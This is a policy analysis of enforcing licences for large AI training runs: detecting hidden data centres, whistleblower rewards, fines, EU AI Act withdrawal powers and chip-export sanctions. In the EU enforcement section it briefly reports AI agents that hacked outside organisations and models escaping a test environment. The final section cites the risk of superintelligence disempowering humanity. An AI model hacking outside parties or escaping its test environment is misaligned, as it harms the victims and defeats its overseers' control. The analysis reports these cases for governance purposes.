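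A national authority could manage a list of sites that draw 10 MW. The world may have no more than about 1,300 data centres of that size, although this is probably an undercount, and the authority would need to visit only those on its own territory. At 0.1 MW, the list would include millions of ordinary businesses with similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten note that getting electricity records depends on the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government might not get. A licensing authority could require that cooperation by law from utilities in its own country.

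Permits can show where a data centre is and who owns it. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application may list the number and power of the generators, the planned buildings and the company behind them, and local governments often publish these documents online. An unlicensed developer could apply for an ordinary data centre permit without mentioning training, so the licensing authority would have to compare the permits with its own register. It should then visit any large site that appears on one list but not the other.

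Purchases leave another set of records. At $30,000 a chip, the price used earlier, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million before the owner paid for a building, transformers or cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists financial audits and information from data centre suppliers among the ways to find undeclared sites. It treats both as supplements because companies can forge documents. Forgery is riskier when several firms hold records of the same transaction. If a supplier's records show 40 large chillers going to an address where the buyer reports a warehouse, an investigator has good reason to visit.

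These sources are most useful together. Permit records may reveal a building that looks unremarkable from above, and a utility may notice one that never appeared in the news. Spreading training over many smaller sites would weaken the evidence from images and electricity records, but the people involved could still report it.

### Staff and whistleblowers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on certain AI research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Neither method depends on how a building looks or needs new technology.

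Large AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might know that a building contained thousands of AI chips even if they knew nothing about the model.

The more people an unlicensed project involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. As a rough illustration, if each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26%. But people who work together do not decide independently, and a developer would choose loyal staff, so Baker and colleagues call the reliability of whistleblower programmes unclear.

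Paying whistleblowers could make reports more likely. Scher models the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The minimum fine of $1 million a day in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would reach $90 million over a three-month violation, so a reward at the same percentages would be $9 million to $27 million. But a shell company might never pay its fine, so an AI authority would probably need its own fund for whistleblowers to trust that they would be paid. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the report independently.

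Whistleblowers also need a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies routinely send relevant employees to private meetings with inspectors, so that attending would not identify anyone as an informer. This could work at a licensed company that also runs an unlicensed project. A wholly secret developer would send nobody, so the authority would have to rely on anonymous channels and suppliers' staff.

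Job changes are a weaker clue. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if one obscure company hired a dozen of them. But researchers change employers for many reasons. A government that tracked where they worked could also easily abuse the information, and Scher warns that safeguards against political repression are needed. Staff numbers may shrink as AI systems do more of the research, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

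A tip helps only if inspectors can act on it. An authority could ask a court for a search warrant within its own country. Abroad, it would need an agreement such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation.

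### Unlicensed runs inside known data centres

A company could train a model without permission on declared chips in a registered data centre. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from undeclared data centres. The authority already knows where the chips are, but it has to find out what they are being used for.

Inspectors could look for an unlicensed run by accounting for chip time, much as a tax inspector compares a shop's takings with its stock. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. If its owner declares jobs that used 600,000 chip-days and says the chips were otherwise idle, the remaining 300,000 would have been enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle. Inspectors could also rerun small parts of a declared job to check that it produced the results the owner reported.

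In principle, the authority could make these checks without seeing a company's trade secrets. Baker and colleagues describe three technical systems for this: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. Each would need more research before it could withstand a determined opponent. Their other three methods are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence work, which governments could start using much sooner.

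Baker and colleagues designed these systems to work even against a government trying to deceive other governments, possibly with help from its chip makers and cloud companies. A national licensing authority has an easier job if it can trust those firms. It could, for instance, use the chips' own performance counters instead of separate sensors. A cloud provider would also have records of how many chips each customer rented and for how long.

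Software may be able to tell training from other work without looking at the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the most challenging disguised workloads. Even at 98.2%, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 180. A flagged job should therefore lead to questions rather than a penalty.

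Training itself is not an offence. Thousands of companies adapt small models or train their own below any likely threshold, so an inspector would also need to know the size of the run and whether the customer had a licence. Baker and colleagues consider this sort of classification too coarse to verify detailed rules by itself. It would be more useful for choosing which customers to audit, particularly those who had declared no training.

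### What exposed boats and drug laboratories

Illegal fishing crews have to go where the fish are, and the squid boats off North Korea could hardly work without the lamps that revealed them. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is heat, which the operator must remove to run thousands of chips. But a data centre can be almost anywhere with enough power, so investigators cannot concentrate on a few known areas.

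Investigators looking for a data centre have more time than the crews chasing drug flights over Colombia, who located only about one in eight of the planes they pursued. A data centre stays in the same place for years, so they can return with better images or a new tip.

The run may last only a few weeks, however. A developer with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days. An AI authority that took ten months to act after an inspection, as the FDA did with Empower Pharmacy, would act only after the run had finished. Closing the building then would not recover a copy of the model already taken elsewhere.

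Investigators could trace a home methamphetamine laboratory's ingredients to a supplier using evidence such as the lot numbers on discarded pseudoephedrine bottles. They could trace chips by serial number too, but only after somebody had found the chips. A training run also causes none of the fires and toxic waste that drew attention to the laboratories, and its owner need not keep buying supplies. Finding an unlicensed developer is therefore likely to depend more on records and informants than finding a laboratory did.

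### How to test the search

A government could test how well these methods work with a blind search. Officials would use confidential tax, utility and planning records to compile a verified list of every data centre above 1 MW in one region. A separate team would then try to find the sites without seeing the list, using only the evidence an authority would normally have. Comparing the team's findings with the list would show what share of sites it found at each size, and how many hospitals and warehouses it wrongly flagged as data centres.

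The sample would not have to be very large. If the team found all of 60 randomly chosen sites above 10 MW, officials could be 95% confident that the method finds at least 95% of such sites. If the team found only half of the sampled sites between 1 and 10 MW, the authority would know it could not rely on the search to enforce a threshold of 10^25 operations.

Two teams could also estimate how many sites both had missed. Suppose one uses satellite images and finds 80 sites, while the other uses permits and electricity records and finds 60, with 48 sites on both lists. The image team has found 48 of the other team's 60, or 80%. If it found the same share of all sites, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 92 of them, so both have missed about eight. The real number could be higher, because a site that is hard to find by one method may also be hard to find by the other.

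Monitoring inside known data centres needs its own trial. The authority could commission a harmless training job at a commercial cloud provider, with senior management's consent but without telling the staff who monitor customers. It could then record whether anyone noticed, how long that took and how many innocent customers came under suspicion. Because both trials would involve cooperative owners, they would probably overstate the chance of catching a developer who was trying to hide, so a poor result would be more conclusive than a good one.

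## Does an unlicensed AI developer need customers and a country?

Inspectors who find an unlicensed training run still need something to threaten its owner with. Port authorities can put pressure on a fishing company because it has to sell its catch, but the owner of an AI model may be able to profit without selling anything.

Whether a developer needs customers depends largely on how much it spends. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 for each hour one chip ran. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. A rich individual could pay for the smaller run without needing to earn the money back. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projects that the biggest run possible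 by 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Investors putting in that much expect revenue, which usually comes from customers.

The table gives a rough rating of how well each lever reaches four kinds of developer.

| Lever | Sells access | Gives weights away | Uses model internally | Backed by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Strong | Weak | Only through other products | Only abroad |
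| Cloud providers | Strong | Strong until release | Strong if it rents chips | Only abroad |
| Payment firms | Strong | Weak | Weak | Only abroad |
| App stores | Moderate | Weak | None | Only abroad |
| Investors | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Insurers | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | None |
| Staff | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Courts | Strong | Strong until release | Strong once they know | Only abroad |

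### A company that sells access

Most leading developers keep their models' weights on servers and charge customers for access. A court can take an unlicensed model run this way off the market by ordering the company, or its cloud provider, to shut down the servers.

Large developers depend heavily on a few cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the computing commitments in Anthropic's draft share prospectus, including $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, so they would probably stop serving it only if the law required them to. A small developer matters less to its cloud provider but can move to another one more easily.

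Most hospitals that buy compounded drugs use only registered suppliers, and most businesses would probably buy AI only from licensed developers. A bank that bought from an unlicensed AI company would struggle to defend the decision if something went wrong. Individuals may be less careful, as the trade in copied weight-loss drugs showed. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, but people can often reach the same model through a web browser.

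Payment firms have a better record against sellers that ignore the law. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam they studied. Those sellers could replace a blocked website in a day, but finding another bank was harder. An unlicensed AI company could ask for cryptocurrency, but it would lose most ordinary customers.

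Insurers and investors can also put pressure on a developer. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how commercial property owners facing higher insurance premiums installed new roofs to bring them down. They concede that insurers struggle to assess opaque AI systems, and they do not claim that market forces are enough to protect the public. Under a licensing regime, an insurer could refuse to cover an unlicensed developer without having to judge its model.

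### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act contains perhaps the clearest existing power to remove a model from a market. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents. If those leave questions open, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. It can then require the provider to change its practices or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using this third power, the office can hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally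 binding.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" a withdrawal, and a provider that refuses can be fined, even though "request" sounds optional. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has used its milder powers so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over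 AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission does not appear to have ordered anyone to withdraw a model by early December.

One constraint is staff, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Older models also generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

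The office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those companies are customers of the model's developer, so they may notice a problem before an inspector does.

A withdrawal would be easier to justify under a licensing law. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A licensing authority would only have to show that the provider had no licence.

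### What happened when governments restricted AI services

Italy provides the best evidence of how users respond to losing access. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, which probably explains much of the recovery.

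The Italian order therefore worked better on the company than on its users. OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks to get back into a market of nearly 60 million people. An unlicensed developer that needed revenue would have a similar reason to cooperate, even if many of its users got round the block.

South Korea took narrower action against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek made changes. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so other companies could offer the model on their own servers throughout the suspension.

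In the most recent case, the developer's own government imposed the restrictions. In June 2026, after the United States imposed new export restrictions on Anthropic, the company announced that it would abruptly disable its most advanced models, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul la modelele*. Nobody seems to have published figures on what its users did instead. The order showed how quickly a government can act against a company in its jurisdiction that keeps its model weights on its own servers.

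### A developer that gives its weights away

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no authority can collect all the copies. When the New England Compounding Center recalled its steroid injections, its shipping records showed which clinics had them. No record shows everyone who has a published model, because people who download it can pass it on.

The law can still cover a model released for free. The EU's definition of making a model available on the market, given in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes supply "in return for payment or free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist might argue that publishing a model was not commercial. S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress, would count an open-source release as deployment.

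These rules help most before publication, when the developer may still need a cloud provider to train the model and often has investors or another business to protect. After publication, a court can punish the developer and order large websites to remove the files. That makes the model harder for casual users to find, but a determined criminal only has to find one remaining copy.

Cloud companies can also refuse to run the published model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that retraining a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but controls imposed by the platform that runs it can survive. Those controls don't apply to a copy on the user's own computer.

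Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the most capable free models, those with published weights, have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026. A rule that relied on closing markets to unlicensed developers would therefore miss some very capable developers.

### A company that keeps its model to itself

A hedge fund could train a model to trade shares and never let an outsider use it. The model would have no customers to check its licence, and no app store or payment firm would handle it. Jeremy Howard, who opposes licensing, expects companies that cannot lawfully sell their models to use them internally instead.

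It is unclear how far the EU's rules cover such a company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the obligations would apply.

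The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may help to settle this. Euronews reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Commission cannot act on a model that hacked outside organisations during testing, it probably cannot act on one that a hedge fund quietly uses for trading.

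A licensing law that covered training itself would avoid this gap. The authority could then threaten the company's other business. A hedge fund needs its own financial licence, investors and a broker, so it has plenty to lose if an employee reports it. A private group with no other business has much less to lose. The authority would have to rely on cloud providers to refuse it access to chips, or on courts to punish its members.

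### What a $180 million fine would mean

S. 2938 would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing, so a violation lasting 180 days would cost at least $180 million. The fine would not apply to training without permission.

| Comparison | Amount | $180 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest run covered by the bill (10^26 operations) | About $140 million | About 130% |
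| Training Grok 4 | $490 million | 37% |
| OpenAI's research and development computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | 3.6% |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 1.1% |

The first figure assumes the same cost per chip-hour as for Grok 4. The OpenAI figure is from Epoch AI, which estimates that about a tenth of that spending went on the final training runs of released models and the rest on experiments and other research. The Anthropic figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and works out at about $90 million a day. The fine would ruin many small developers, but Anthropic would earn enough to cover it in two days.

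The fine also matters less to the largest developers as their costs rise. Epoch AI found that the cost of leading training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, a fine equal to 37% of the cost of a leading run would equal about 15% a year later. Growth may have slowed a little. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that costs have risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, compared with about eighteenfold under the earlier trend.

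In the economic model of deterrence, the fine needed to deter a developer depends on how much it would gain by breaking the law and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion more by starting immediately than by waiting for a licence, and has a one-in-four chance of being convicted and fined $180 million. The expected penalty is only $45 million, so the company would still expect to profit. To cancel out the expected gain, the fine would have to be $8 billion, or about $44 million a day for six months. Faster licensing would also help, because the company would gain less by not waiting.

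The EU's percentage fine scales better with a company's size. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue were twice its first-half figure, a 3% fine would be nearly $1 billion. But the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a company growing this fast. A new developer with no revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million, roughly the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations.

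### Prison, industry bans and dissolution

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes prison terms, industry bans and the power to dissolve a company, none of which are in S. 2938. Each penalty would work best on a different target.

The threat of prison can deter executives even when their company could easily pay a fine, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insure against it. As with other crimes, a very long maximum sentence would probably add little deterrence. Prison also does little to deter someone in a country that will not extradite them.

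The ten-year industry ban would be a severe penalty for AI researchers, who can earn a great deal and whose skills quickly become outdated. Even a small chance of losing ten years' pay may persuade an engineer to refuse unlicensed work or report it. Some might move to a country that ignored the ban, which could strengthen an unlicensed project there.

Dissolution takes away everything a company has, so it is an enormous penalty for a firm like Anthropic, which Parekh says is valued at around $2 trillion, and almost no penalty for a shell company set up to rent chips for three months. Courts might also hesitate to dissolve a company if hospitals and banks relied on its models. If executives expected that hesitation, the threat would deter them less.

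Courts could instead order a developer to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. As with the seizure of a fishing boat, the owner loses what it spent, which for Grok 4 would have been $490 million. Deletion works only if the owner has no hidden copy.

### Developers with a state behind them

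A government can supply nearly everything that other developers need from a market, including money, electricity and customers, and its courts will not punish a project it wants to succeed. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Foreign governments can still restrict the project's supply of chips, bar its products from their markets and arrest its staff if they travel. These measures may slow the project or make it more expensive. They are unlikely to stop a large country that regards the project as essential to its security, because the country loses only foreign sales and some imports.

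A private developer sheltered by a small state is more vulnerable. Its host might offer cheap power and impose no rules, much as some countries offer flags of convenience to shipowners. But the host would probably have to import its chips, and the developer would often want customers abroad, so other countries could put pressure on the host.

### Could countries get yellow cards for AI?

The EU's card system for fishing nations pressures a government by threatening all of its country's fish exports to the EU. An AI version could begin with a yellow card listing the reforms a country must make, such as a licensing law, a chip registry and powers for inspectors. If the country refused, a red card could stop exports of advanced chips to it and bar models developed there from other countries' markets.

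Belfield proposes something close to the chip half of this system. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He points out that the goods that nuclear exporting countries control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few exporting countries could therefore enforce the agreement if they worked together.

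The threat of losing chip imports could work well on a small host country. If a country earned $50 million a year from an unlicensed developer but planned to import $1 billion of chips for its lawful data centres, it would have a strong reason to close the developer down. Lawful companies would press for this too, as Thai fish exporters had reason to when the EU gave Thailand a yellow card, a warning that it could ban the country's fish over illegal fishing.

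The main argument against AI cards is that they would be weakest against the countries that matter most. China, for example, had not received a fishing card by the end of 2025. In AI, the United States controls much of the chip supply, and China is building its own supply. Both could retaliate. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google.

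Even close allies may object to such controls. After the American order on Anthropic in June, the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). A country that lost access to American chips might also turn to Chinese suppliers, leaving the card's issuers with less influence over it.

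A red card would also work slowly, because a developer could keep using the chips it already had. A ban on sales would have little effect on a developer that kept its model private or published it for free.

Proving that a country deserved a card would be difficult as well. Officials can see whether a government has passed a licensing law and hired inspectors, but not whether someone is running hidden training. A country could adopt all the required rules without enforcing any of them. Belfield expects that institutions like these may take years or decades to build. He also says the case for them would be much weaker if large concentrations of chips became unnecessary, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread across many sites.

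### Evidence that would settle the question

If the Commission ever orders a provider to withdraw a model, researchers could repeat the Italian study on a larger scale by comparing use in the EU with use elsewhere and counting the people who reached the model through other countries. A lasting fall in use would show that closing a market can protect the public directly. If use recovered within days but the company changed its conduct to get back into the market, the measure would work only on developers that want the revenue.

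Governments could survey large chip owners to find out how many could do without legal sales. They could ask every organisation able to carry out a training run of 10^25 operations whether it sells access to its models, publishes their weights or uses them internally, and what share of its income depends on them. If nearly all of these organisations had customers and other businesses in countries with licensing laws, closing those markets to unlicensed developers would affect most potential offenders. The survey would miss secret developers.

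The new American licensing rule for chip shipments to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries offers a partial test of country-level sanctions. Researchers could track whether those governments tighten their checks on data centres in the hope of easier access to chips, and whether similar countries outside the rule do the same. They would also need to count the buyers who switch to Chinese chips, since a country that can replace its supplier has little reason to tighten its checks.

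## How much unlicensed training could a regime tolerate?

Fines, prison terms and market closures would not stop every unlicensed AI developer, just as no measure has stopped all illegal fishing or every drug laboratory. Fisheries officials can tolerate some poaching because a fish stock can usually replace what a few poachers take. An AI authority could tolerate some unlicensed training only if the resulting harm was limited or reversible.

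### Why a finished model is hard to undo

The New England Compounding Center made only about 17,000 contaminated vials, which limited the harm they could do. The harm from a published or stolen model isn't limited in this way, because people can keep copying it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It classes four as reversible, including weak enforcement and cheating on chip monitoring, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

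Creation alone is on that list because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted a model. Training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves more along the way. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

An authority therefore has to act before the training run ends. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who arrive after training ends can seize the data centre, but they may then have to search for a few chips that could be anywhere.

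This argument does not apply to every unlicensed model. Most would probably resemble models that people can already use, and if an unlicensed chatbot gave bad tax advice, a court could order its owner to shut it down. But Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad. It includes models that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. He also concedes that nobody can yet reliably measure which models qualify.

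### Ten attempts

Suppose ten groups each try to train a dangerous model without a licence, and the authority has an 80% chance of stopping each one. On average, two groups will finish. The chance that the authority stops all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one finishes is about 89%.

If the authority has a 99% chance of stopping each of ten groups, the chance that at least one finishes falls to about 10%. To get that down to 1%, it would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. In general, with n attempts and a probability s of stopping each, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − s^n.

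The formula assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that every group is equally hard to stop and that the outcomes are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all ten groups used the same loophole, they would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance that anyone finishes would be only 20%, but if one group finished, all ten would. The average number of groups that finish would still be two.

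Good enforcement may also discourage people from trying. If an authority stopped 80% of attempts, reducing the number of attempts from ten to three would lower the chance of at least one success from 89% to 49%. Raising the stopping rate to about 94% for all ten attempts would have the same effect. With three attempts and a 99% stopping rate, the chance would be 3%.

### How fast training gets cheaper

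The number of attempts also depends on how many groups can afford one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how money becomes performance in two steps. An investment i buys compute f_h(i), and algorithms turn that compute into performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Cheaper chips increase the compute a given investment buys, and better algorithms increase the performance a given amount of compute yields.

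These improvements let more groups afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and let every group get more performance for its money. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The largest investors still tend to reach new capabilities first, so a licensing authority that watches them should get some warning of what smaller groups will later be able to do.

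Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The best-known figure, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is about threefold a year. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold.

Ho has since suggested a faster rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds yearly rates of 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. MIRI, where Barnett also works, wants governments to halt the development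 of superintelligence.

Nobody should rely on a single estimate of yearly progress. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so some estimates rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got a median of about tenfold a year from one method but called that method quite unreliable. Ho points out that tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs.

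Small groups may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, which Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a run of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so the pattern may not hold for real models.

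A small group can reduce the compute it needs by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites an early example in which distillation preserved 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Licensed companies could make this harder by watching for customers who collect outputs in bulk.

The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today. The costs cover only computing for the final run, at the earlier estimate of about $2 per chip-hour, and exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

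| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s for a three-month run, three years from now | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | $14 million |
| Twofold | 400 | $1.8 million |
| Threefold | 120 | $520,000 |
| Tenfold | 3 | $14,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the fastest rates may not apply to small groups. But even at threefold a year, the project would shrink from a sizeable data centre to one that ordinary air-conditioning could cool, which is far too small for satellite searches to find.

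Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model to get a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This affects how many people could afford to use an unlicensed model once it existed, but not how many could train one.

### More developers under the same rule

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year, because budgets grow and chips improve. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These are counts of released models rather than developers, and the forecast extrapolates from trends up to 2023.

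They also tested a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the licensing authority's workload manageable, but a model dangerous enough to need a licence in 2026 could fall below the threshold by 2028 even though it was just as dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. Its draft agreement bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval above 10^22. It also bars anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so the limit gives good protection at first. But if algorithms became ten times more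 efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six months. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which is far more intrusive than licensing large data centres.

Smuggling of a constant share of chips would also become more dangerous over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 1% were always smuggled, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year, each year's smuggled chips could train 7.5 times as many models of that capability as the previous year's.

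If more groups were capable of unlicensed training, there would probably be more attempts. If attempts doubled each year, from 10 to 20 to 40, and the authority still stopped 99% of them, the yearly chance of at least one success would rise from 10% to 18% to 33%. Over all three years, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%.

### What delay is worth

Enforcement that eventually fails can still delay unlicensed training. If the number of groups attempting it stayed at ten a year, an authority that stopped 80% of them would first fail after little more than a year, on average, and one that stopped 99% would first fail after about ten years.

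In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She says governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking. Limited controls on the spread of models lengthen the buffer, and so does spotting the capability earlier.

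Toner supports such delays but thinks trying to keep a capability scarce forever would be ineffective and oppressive. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

The buffer may be short. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that controls on the spread of models can gain a few months at most, because free models follow the leading ones so closely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. But these gaps arose while developers were free to publish their models. A licensing regime that restricted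 publication might lengthen them, at least until an unlicensed group could train an equivalent model itself.

A delay of a few months might give defenders enough time to patch widely used software, but not to improve security at every hospital and power company. It would still postpone some harm, as the 1995 methamphetamine closures did, and it could do more lasting good if defenders used the time well.

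Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues instead want a delay so that researchers can work out how to make such systems safe. They think the delay might have to last decades, so a buffer of a few months would be almost useless to them.

### Is one unlicensed model too many?

Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligent AI could permanently disempower humanity, wherever it was built. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so a halt must cover every country. On this view, an authority with a 99% chance of stopping each of ten attempts to build superintelligence would still fail, because there would be about a 10% chance that at least one attempt succeeded. Their draft tolerates stray chips, as long as no owner has enough to train a dangerous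 model.

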